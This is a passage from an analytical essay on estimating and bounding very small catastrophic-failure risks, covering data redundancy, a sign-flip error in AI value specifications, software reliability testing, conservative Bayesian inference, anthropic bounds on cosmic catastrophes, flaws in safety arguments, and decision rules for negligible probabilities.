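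Redundancy easily handles a cosmic ray flipping the sign bit. With five copies and daily resets, the chance of losing a particular bit in a billion years is about 10^-20. But redundancy would not have prevented OpenAI's error with GPT-2, which was a design mistake that every copy of the program would have contained. One participant in a forum discussion hoped that a more brain-like system would change its motives gradually, notice the conflict, and alert its programmers before the reversal was complete. GPT-2 had no such mechanism, and whether future systems will have one depends on how people build them.

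The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general precaution in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He argued that an AI system's design should be far from any design that would produce outcomes worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. A system that contains a complete description of what people value is dangerously close, because reversing the sign of that description would turn it into a description of what is worst for them. Limiting a system to the information it needs for a narrow task would not prevent it from doing great damage if it went wrong, but it would lack the information needed to aim for the worst outcomes.

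A machine's commands can be stored as very different bit patterns, much as error-correcting codes keep valid messages far apart. Suppose a machine stores "protect" as sixteen zeros and "destroy" as sixteen ones, and stops if it reads any other pattern. All sixteen bits would have to flip to turn one command into the other. But this protects only against flipped bits. If a programmer mixes up the two commands in the routine that reads them, that one mistake has the same effect as flipping all sixteen. For real protection, the machine should be unable to carry out the worst command, whatever its memory contains.

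That protection also prevents a system from pursuing human values on its own, because the system lacks a full description of them. The protection conflicts with Forethought's plan for lasting institutions, which depends on storing detailed values and giving capable AI systems the power to act on them. The more completely such an institution preserved its founders' values, the more damage a reversed sign could do.

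## What tests and history can show

The failure rate that designers calculate for an archive is an estimate, however carefully they separate the copies and guard against shared flaws. The most direct way to check it is to run the system and see whether it fails. Checking a very small rate this way requires an extremely long record without failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−pn), which is about 5% when pn is 3. If p were above 3/n, there would therefore be at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. When no failure is seen, statisticians call 3/n an upper bound on p at 95% confidence, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. (For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.) The probability that p is actually below 3/n also depends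 on what was known before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free operation needed | Time needed with a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 × 10^9 hours, or 340,000 years | 4 months |
| 10^-11 per year | 3 × 10^11 years | 300,000 years |
| 10^-22 per year | 3 × 10^22 years | 3 × 10^16 years |

The first row is the aviation limit, and the second is the rate that keeps the cumulative failure probability to 1% over a billion years. Demonstrating the second rate on a single system would take about 22 times the age of the universe. One failure during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to 4.7/n, so the test would have to run almost 60% longer.

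Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but running a million copies for four months will not expose a part that wears out after ten years or a flaw that appears on a particular later date. The method also cannot be used on a civilisation, because nobody can run many copies of one.

### Testing very reliable software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Testers with one computer would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 would wait 114 years. Such computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

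Programmers usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs at first and on fewer than one in a thousand after several repairs. If its failure rate kept falling along the same curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

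Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same target falls to 1.3 years. Testers could similarly put a billion simulated questions to the judges of a long-lasting institution, who may face only one unprecedented question per century. The result would apply to the real questions only if the simulated ones were a fair sample of them, and nobody knows how to sample questions that have no precedent.

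Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a set of beliefs about the failure rate, called a *prior*, and revises them as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

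t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours has an even chance of running for another thousand. An archive that has lasted a thousand years has about a one in a million chance of lasting another billion years. To have a 99% chance of that, it would already have to be 99 billion years old.

An observer who is more confident in a program before a short test can be more confident after it, but the test itself adds little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer can test a program for only a thousand hours but needs to believe that it will probably run for a million without failing. The observer essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

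Littlewood and Strigini found most of the usual evidence for such beliefs weak. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 92%. As calculated earlier, a civilisation that redesigns its archive every thousand years can allow each new design only about a one in 10^8 chance of a fatal flaw. To show this by the formula, it would need a record of about 100 million successful designs, but it will make only a million in a billion years. A mathematical proof can give much more confidence, but only that the program matches a formal description, which may leave out something important about the world.

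Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might build an extremely reliable system but not know how reliable it was until after a great deal of use. They thought it better to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time took this approach. They told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have separate safety systems.

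### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can honestly state a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now called *conservative Bayesian inference*, that doesn't require one. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous faults. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

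Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, applied it to aircraft software. If p is the chance that the software is free of dangerous faults, and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it isn't, the chance of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not, so if faults are the only danger, the chance of survival never falls below p. The next table gives the worst-case chance of continued operation after a failure-free record, for two values of p.

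| Future operation compared with the past record | 90% confident of no faults | 99% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Equally long | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as long | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| A million times as long | 90.0% | 99.0% |

A record without failures helps a lot in predicting whether a system will fail over a future period of similar length, but hardly at all over one a million times longer. In the worst case, a faulty system fails so rarely that it probably would not have failed during the record, yet often enough that it will almost certainly fail within the horizon.

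The earlier example avoided this problem by assuming that only two hazard rates were possible. To meet a 1% budget over a billion years, the analyst had to raise their confidence that the rate was not the dangerous one, 10^-6 per year, from 90% to more than 99%. About 2.5 million failure-free years of operation, added up over many copies, would be enough, but only because the analyst has ruled out every rate in between. If the dangerous rate were 10^-9 per year, reaching the same confidence would take 2.5 billion years of operation, and a system with that rate would still have a 63% chance of failing within a billion years.

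So nearly everything depends on how to justify 99% confidence that a system has no fatal flaw. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many out of a hundred similar, approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a software fault, or counting how many have failed so far. By the rule of three, supporting 99% confidence requires about 300 similar systems without a fatal flaw. Even 300 archives that have never failed might all contain a flaw that appears only after thirty thousand years.

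Assessors who state fewer prior beliefs may need many more failure-free tests to justify the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many demands a program must handle without failure to justify 99% confidence that it will also handle the next 46. With a complete prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. When they specified only the share of that prior's belief in each of three ranges, the worst-case answer rose to 46,861.

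A failure during the test can be much more damaging. If the assessor's lowest range includes a failure probability of zero, the pessimistic reading treats all the belief in that range as belief in perfection, which a single failure disproves. No amount of later success can restore the required confidence unless the assessor also has evidence that the program is very reliable though imperfect. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too harsh by saying that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's evidence allows. They cite the 2009 formal verification of the operating-system kernel seL4 as an example of work that can support strong beliefs. They also warn that even slight correlation between tests can change the results significantly.

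Past operation is weaker evidence of safety when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which driverless cars move to a new setting that is probably no more dangerous than the old one. With 200 safe trials in the new setting, the worst-case confidence that the cars are safe enough is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%. More trials from the old setting would not raise it further, because the assessor's starting beliefs about the cars and the two settings limit it.

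### Counting near failures

If a system fails only when several things go wrong together, engineers can learn from the occasions when just some of them do. These precursors are far more common than full failures, so engineers can use them to test assumptions, such as whether the faults occur independently, within a reasonable time.

A good example is the petabyte store with five copies of every bit, which loses a bit only if at least three copies flip on the same day. At Finnveden's flip rate, independent errors should occur this often:

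| Copies of the same bit that flip on one day | Expected frequency across the store |
|---|---|
| One | 600,000 times a day |
| Two | Once in 150 years |
| Three | Once in 10 trillion years |

Triple failures are too rare to wait for, but double failures are a sensitive test of whether errors are independent. If they are, the chance of any double failure in the first year is about 0.7%. If a shared cause, such as a power surge that reaches two chips, produces one double failure a year on average, the chance of at least one in the first year is 63%, about 90 times as high. An engineer who gave the shared cause a 10% chance should raise that to about 91% after seeing a double failure in the first year.

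A higher flip rate could also explain a double failure. For doubles to occur once a year by coincidence, bits would have to flip about twelve times as often as expected, and the store would record more than seven million single flips a day instead of 600,000. If the single count is normal, a higher flip rate is not the cause. The cause might be a defective cell that the daily reset cannot repair, which would make the calculation wrong for a different reason.

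Ten years without a double failure is also informative, because the rule of three then limits the rate of double failures to 0.3 a year. The store has about 220 million single flips a year, so at most about one flip in 700 million comes with a second flip in another copy of the same bit. No test that counts only complete failures could measure the dependence between copies this precisely.

Even so, the count of double failures doesn't show whether triple failures are rare enough. If doubles might occur 0.3 times a year, triples stay below 10^-11 a year only if no more than about one double in 30 billion spreads to a third copy. A cause that usually damages two chips may be unable to reach a third, or it may reach all five whenever it is strong enough.

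Butler and Finelli similarly warn that tests can miss dependence between separately written programs. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them should fail together about three times in 10^10 hours. If the true rate of joint failures is one in 10^7 hours, more than 300 times higher, a hundred-year test would probably not record one, and the testers might take that as proof of independence. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's could detect dependence because their programs failed often, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment of that kind can establish independence at extremely low failure rates.

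Some failures have no precursors. An asteroid can destroy every site without any earlier double errors, and a clock routine can work perfectly until the day it erases everything. A saboteur may deliberately avoid any partial failure that would give a warning. Counting precursors is most useful for causes that vary in strength and usually do limited damage.

The records also need enough detail. If the store logged only the total number of errors, a double failure would look like two ordinary flips. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a related problem with driverless cars, where a safety monitor can brake needlessly or miss a real danger. They found that records that don't distinguish these two errors can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

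### What nature has already tested

Natural events have tested some physical dangers for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck Earth, the Moon and the stars since those bodies formed. According to *Destroying the universe*, the most energetic cosmic ray detected could produce a collision with about 50 times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. If N natural collisions equivalent to a collider's have occurred without a disaster, and the collider will produce M, the rule of three limits the total risk from the collider to about 3M/N.

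The argument requires physicists to look for natural collisions that are equivalent in the relevant conditions as well as in energy. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies forward at high speed, whereas a head-on collision between two beams can leave some of it almost still. A dangerous particle might pass through Earth in the first case and stay there in the second.

Cosmic rays are much weaker evidence about what a very advanced civilisation could do. Some physicists in the survey on vacuum decay gave a zero probability that it could be triggered, because nature would already have done so. *Destroying the universe* accepts this for ordinary accelerators, but points out that cosmic-ray collisions almost always involve only two particles. High-energy collisions of three are very rare, and collisions of many have never happened. Triggering decay through the Higgs field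 would probably take a very large number of particles in a carefully prepared state, so natural collisions put no limit on the risk from such an experiment. The heat of the early universe is also weak evidence, because direct evidence for its temperature stops far below the relevant energies.

Earth's own survival is also unreliable evidence that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would be lost before intelligent life could evolve, but any observers who did exist would still look back on billions of years without such a catastrophe. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

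Some survival is still informative. In the earlier example with two possible hazard rates, the analyst was already there when the period began. If the rate were high, most people who ever lived would live early in that period, so finding oneself late in it is evidence for a low rate. Earth's survival through its first few billion years does not provide this kind of evidence, because nobody could have observed those years, whatever the rate.

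One way to avoid the bias is to look at objects whose destruction would have left observers on Earth alive. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. If one had, its gravity would still reveal it. This is good evidence unless the destruction of one planet would also have destroyed Earth, for example by releasing more of the dangerous particles. Observations of planets passing in front of other stars, and of stars more than 10 billion years old, reduce that concern.

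None of this works for vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble destroy another planet before it reached Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets that late, and most observers would live on older ones. With a mean time of a billion years between catastrophes, a region is about 60 times less likely to survive for 9.1 billion years than for 5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date and multiplied it by

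exp(−t/τ)

where t is the date of formation and τ the mean time to a catastrophe. The result is the spread of formation dates that observers should expect to find. For Earth's late date not to be a surprise, τ has to be more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, or 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They summarise this as at most about one catastrophe per 10^9 years.

The calculation assumes that the rate has stayed constant, that the estimate of planet formation is roughly right, and that life takes about as long to produce observers on late planets as on early ones. It also assumes that humanity is a typical observer. Tegmark and Bostrom expect errors in the physical inputs to change the bound by at most a modest factor.

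The physicist Adrian Kent found a more serious flaw in the first version. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he points out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms. If the danger begins only at formation and stays constant afterwards, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so Earth's formation date is not evidence of the rate. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have prevented the planet from forming. Vacuum decay is one, and Tegmark and Bostrom's revised paper uses Earth's formation date only for that case.

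Even if the bound is correct, it is fairly weak. They conclude that a catastrophe from outside is "highly unlikely" in the next billion years, but the chance would be 60% at their 99.9% confidence limit and 33% at their 95% limit. Keeping the chance below 1% over that period requires a rate about a hundred times lower than one in 10^9 per year. The true rate may well be that low, but we cannot establish this from Earth's formation date.

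Tegmark and Bostrom also derive a limit on the risk from particle accelerators. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, which lowers the bound to 10^-12 per year. Kent replies that under the report's most cautious assumptions the factor is only ten, which gives 10^-10. The report treated those assumptions as unlikely, but supporting a bound of 10^-12 would require showing that they are extraordinarily unlikely.

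Most new technologies have no natural record, and one invented tomorrow would have no record at all. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and other dangers that people created from their analysis. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even without any selection effect, that long without a total failure would only limit the yearly rate to less than about 4%.

### Approval in stages

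Regulators approve aircraft without proof that a type will be safe for its whole working life, and Rushby and colleagues explain how this can be reasonable. An airliner type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights, but only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests are too few to support a prediction for the whole fleet over several decades, but together with confidence in the software, they may be enough for the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports approving a larger fleet for the next six.

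Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this practice into a method for keeping risk acceptable while a new system comes into use. At each review, the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the system will run without failure for a limited period ahead.

Strigini's slides for a 2025 workshop give an example that shows both the strength and the drawback of the approach. Suppose 90% of new airliner types have an accident rate of at most 10^-7 per flight, and the other 10% have a rate of 10^-2. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 10^-3 per flight. After a thousand safe flights, the risk falls to about 1.5 × 10^-7, because a type with the higher rate would almost certainly have had an accident by then. But someone has to make those thousand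 flights, and the chance of an accident during them is about 10%.

For airliners this can be acceptable, because investigators can ground the type after the first crash and prevent many more. Staged approval limits how much is exposed before a dangerous design is discovered, but it does not make the first failure less likely. If that failure were total, the 10% would be the chance of losing everything, and no later review could undo the loss.

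Approving a system for short periods can also make a large total risk look small. Suppose regulators know only that an archive has run for ten years. Using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, they repeatedly approve it for a further period equal to 1% of its record so far. The first approval lasts about five weeks, and each approval carries a 1% chance of failure. Reaching a billion years takes about 1,850 approvals, and the chance of surviving them all is one in 100 million, the same as the formula would have given at the start for the whole billion years. To keep to a 1% budget, the regulators would have to add up the risk of every approval, including those their successors will grant.

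Introducing a system in stages helps more when designers can keep an early failure local. Engineers could install a new archive design at one of five sites, isolated from the others, and extend it only after a long trial. This protects against flaws that appear during the trial, but not against those that appear only when the sites are connected or on a date far in the future. An experiment that might trigger vacuum decay cannot start with a harmless local trial, because its first failure would be final. Whoever approves it has to rely on the argument for its safety.

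## Whether a target far below the chance of being wrong means anything

An argument for safety can itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only the probability of a disaster if the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

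where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose the designers of an archive calculate a 10^-22 chance of total failure per year. Suppose also that their argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the true hazard rate is one in a million per year if it does. The chance of failure in the first year is then

10^-22 × 0.999 + 10^-6 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-9

The second term is ten trillion times larger than the first. If the designers had calculated 10^-15 or 10^-40 instead, the answer would still be about 10^-9. Physicists sometimes mention figures that small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40.

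The one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed counts only once, like the chance of a design flaw, but if the argument is flawed, failure within a billion years is practically certain. The next table shows the overall probability of total failure for several calculated rates. Its last column assumes that 10^11 star systems all rely on the same argument and that any one of them can destroy everything.

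| Calculated rate per system per year | One system, first year | One system, a billion years | 10^11 systems, a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-11 | 10^-9 | 1.1% | Practically 100% |
| 10^-15 | 10^-9 | 0.1% | Practically 100% |
| 10^-22 | 10^-9 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10^-25 | 10^-9 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For a single system, improving the calculated rate from 10^-15 to 10^-22 makes almost no difference. For a settled galaxy, the same improvement cuts the risk of catastrophe from near certainty to about 1%. Every extra system adds random failures, but the chance of a flaw in a shared argument stays the same however many systems rely on it. If each system relied on a separate argument with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, about 100 million systems would rely on a flawed one, and together they would cause about 100 total failures a year.

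### How often arguments fail

The one in a thousand figure comes from Ord and colleagues, who used the retraction of scientific papers as a rough guide. In a large database of biomedical research, journals retracted about six papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions came from honest mistakes. Serious flaws are probably more common than retractions, since many never lead to one. However, physics may be more reliable than biomedicine.

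An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone. Ord and colleagues therefore think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate for risk analysts. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The best-known analysis of killer strangelets at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to reach a bound of 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

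Checking a model's arithmetic does not reveal what the model leaves out. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A flaw in the theory is even harder to find. Before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Ord and colleagues picked these cases because they went wrong, so they show what kinds of error to expect but not how common the errors are.

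The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use the LHC as an example. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. A critic could reply that 0.15% is too high, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a way for the disaster to happen. Both positions are guesses, and they affect the overall probability far more than the physicists' calculation does.

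Uncertainty could lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it, but when the calculation gives 10^-22, nearly every alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if it had a 90% chance of being wrong, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would put the archive's risk at about 10^-10 per year, still a trillion times the calculated figure.

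### How far independent arguments can lower the risk

A second argument helps if it can hold when the first one fails. If two arguments each have an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the hazard rate is still one in a million per year when both are flawed, the overall risk falls to about 10^-12 per year. Getting below 10^-22 per year would take six such arguments.

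Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy Earth. First, several physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge. If the collider can make black holes, so can cosmic rays, and charged ones would have got stuck in Earth long ago without destroying it. Third, they calculated that stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

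Arguments can have common-cause failures. If 5% of the flaws in such arguments come from a mistake they all share, the chance that every argument is flawed cannot fall below 5 × 10^-5, however many arguments there are. With the same hazard rate as before, the overall risk stays above 5 × 10^-11 per year.

The hazard rate would probably also rise if several good arguments all turned out to be wrong, because the world would then be stranger than physicists thought and a disaster would be more plausible. In the LHC case, if all three conclusions were false, black holes would be stable, neutral and quick to grow, so producing a single one would be enough to cause a disaster.

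Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, testing the model on smaller and more common accidents, and having a separate team criticize the risk assessment. They think such methods could often make errors rarer by several orders of magnitude. If the chance of a flaw fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the archive's overall risk would fall to 10^-12 per year, still ten billion times the calculated 10^-22.

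### Frequencies and beliefs

Whether a target of 10^-22 per year is useful depends on what the number means. As a long-run frequency, it means one failure in 10^22 years of operation, about 700 billion times the age of the universe. But in a galaxy of 10^11 systems, a rate of 10^-22 per system would produce one failure every 100 billion years, whereas 10^-15 would produce one every 10,000 years.

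On this reading, the stricter target matters to someone deciding how many systems may have the power to destroy everything. Someone with only Earth to protect hardly needs it, because a true rate of 10^-15 per year gives a one in a million chance of failure over a billion years, already far below a 1% risk budget.

The number can also be a *degree of belief*, meaning how confident someone is that the failure won't happen. A probability of 10^-22 is about the chance that a fair coin lands heads 73 times in a row, and 10^-15 is about the chance of 50 heads. People can reason sensibly about such odds when they understand the process. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million.

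But even the coin example needs an assumption about the coin. If there is a one in a million chance that it has heads on both sides, the probability of 73 heads is at least one in a million, and so is the probability of 50. Similarly, the archive's designers cannot believe the risk is 10^-22 if they also think a hidden flaw contributes 10^-9. Their estimate of the risk should be the same whether their calculation gave 10^-22 or 10^-15. So on this reading, the stricter target doesn't help the designers of a single archive choose between options, and they would do better to look for flaws.

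The Encyclopedia of Mathematics sums up the French mathematician Émile Borel's view of probability as subjective in theory and objective in practice. People can soon correct mistaken beliefs about dice or traffic accidents by checking them against a record of results, but they will never have such a record for a yearly risk of 10^-22.

### Margins and rankings

A tiny target makes more sense as a *design margin*, a requirement that applies only within a stated model. For example, the requirement might be that random memory errors destroy data less than once in 10^22 years if copies fail independently at the assumed rate. An engineer can check this with a calculation and act on it.

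For the petabyte archive with daily resets, both targets lead to almost the same design, since the stricter one requires at most two more copies of each bit. At Finnveden's assumed flip rate, five copies give a risk of about 10^-13 per year, which meets neither target, while seven give about 5 × 10^-24, which meets both. If bits flip 80 times as often, as the lower error count from the Barcelona prototype suggests, seven copies are enough for the 10^-15 target and nine for the 10^-22 target.

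Those copies protect against underestimating the flip rate. With seven copies, the risk rises with the fourth power of the flip rate, so a design that exactly meets 10^-22 at the expected rate would still meet 10^-15 if bits flipped 56 times as often. This is a good reason to choose a stricter target than the designers need. But the copies don't protect against other kinds of error. A clock routine that erases every copy on the same day would make either design fail.

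The target might instead be used to rank options. If two archives are alike except that one has a calculated rate of 10^-22 and the other 10^-15, the first is better, even if nobody believes either number. But the design with the lower rate usually has extra parts. Over a billion years, it removes a one in a million chance of loss from random errors, so it is worse overall if those parts raise the chance of a fatal flaw by more than that. Few designers could show that a more complicated system adds so little risk, so for a single archive the simpler 10^-15 design may well be the better choice.

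The ranking becomes more reliable when the designs share nearly all their possible flaws, or when many systems will use them. If 10^11 systems used the 10^-15 design, a total failure would be practically certain, so the stricter design would be worth choosing even if it added a one in a hundred chance of a flaw.

### Borel's negligible probabilities

Borel suggested that people may treat an event as impossible when its probability falls below a threshold that depends on the scale. TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments, explains how he chose his figures. About one person in a million died in traffic in Paris before the Second World War, and people went out anyway, so he called 10^-6 negligible on the human scale. For the terrestrial scale, he multiplied this by 10^-9, roughly one divided by the world's population, and got 10^-15.

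Borel also discussed a cosmic scale, usually put at 10^-50, in connection with the chance that physical laws such as Newtonian mechanics could be wrong. *Borel's Law*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes a creationist version in which anything less likely than one in 10^50 has no chance of happening. Borel meant his thresholds as rules of thumb for particular kinds of event, not as mathematical theorems.

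Borel's terrestrial scale adjusts his human scale for the number of people exposed. If a billion people each face a 10^-15 risk, the chance that the event happens to any of them is one in a million, which is negligible on his human scale. But he didn't adjust for how long they are exposed. If a billion people face the same risk every year for a billion years, the event will happen about a thousand times.

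For a settled galaxy, the same method divides 10^-6 by 10^20 system-years, giving a threshold of 10^-26 per system per year. If star formation lasts 10^14 years, the threshold falls to 10^-31. So neither 10^-15 nor 10^-22 is negligible at this scale, though on Earth alone both would be at or below Borel's terrestrial threshold.

A failure probability of 10^-50 per vote is still small enough for the archive. Over 10^14 years, 10^11 copies of the petabyte archive would take about 3 × 10^43 majority votes on their bits. If each vote had a 10^-50 chance of causing a total failure, the overall chance would be about 3 × 10^-7. But no one could be that sure of a physical theory. Borel's example was Newtonian mechanics, which relativity had already shown to be only approximately right when he wrote.

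### Treating small probabilities as zero

Some philosophers want to ignore tiny probabilities even when the stakes are enormous. Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, so a large enough prize can outweigh its low probability, however low. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days if you hand over a little money. The promise is almost certainly false, but if you give it any chance of being true, the stranger can raise the offer until paying seems worthwhile.

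*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the proposal to ignore very small probabilities back to the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Among recent defenders, Bradley Monton argues that people should treat such probabilities as zero, while Nicholas Smith argues that they may but need not. There is little agreement on the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, and thinks the threshold can differ somewhat from person to person.

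Under Monton's threshold, a 10^-15 risk is just large enough to count and a 10^-22 risk isn't. Someone who follows him would pay to reduce a risk from 10^-15 to slightly below the threshold, but would pay nothing to reduce it further. Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. They also stop caring how bad the excluded outcome would be.

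The answer also changes with the unit of time. A risk of 10^-22 per year is below Monton's threshold, but over a billion years it adds up to 10^-13, which is 200 times the threshold. So before ignoring a risk, one has to decide whether to count total failures in different years as one outcome or as separate outcomes. One solution that Kosonen discusses is *tail discounting*, which ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the list. All the ways to lose everything are then together at the bottom of the list, and their probabilities add up.

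This does not solve the problem when different people make the decisions. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance and doesn't try, to save a small cost, the asteroid hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. Similarly, if each of 10^11 star systems in a settled galaxy has a 10^-16 risk of total failure per year and the people there ignore it, the expected number of catastrophes over a billion years is 10,000.

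Kosonen replies that agents could consider whether everyone together has a real chance of making a difference. For a safety target, this means applying the threshold to the systems' combined risk and then dividing the result among them, as with a risk budget. The difficulty is that what one operator ought to do then depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and beyond the operator's influence.

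Ignoring small probabilities also leads people to change their minds predictably. Suppose a total failure requires two accidents in a row, each with a one in 10^8 chance. The combined chance is 10^-16, so a follower of Monton would pay nothing in advance for protection against the second accident. After the first accident, the remaining risk is far above the threshold, and the same person would pay a great deal for that protection. Kosonen shows that a clever trader can exploit such changes to make people pay for something they could have kept for free. She considers this perhaps the hardest problem for the view.

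Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either recommends some equally extreme gambles or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the situation does not avoid this dilemma.

### Letting tiny probabilities count

The alternatives also have uncomfortable consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems clearly worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of about 2 × 10^-22, and dies that night.

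Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series of trades. A *timid* theory rejects some trade that offers an enormous gain for a minute loss of probability. In the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Under a theory with Monton's threshold, about 35,000 trades would still be acceptable, until the ticket's chance of working was close to one in two quadrillion. The theory is timid because, at that point, no gain could justify even the smallest further drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that on such a view, a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life.

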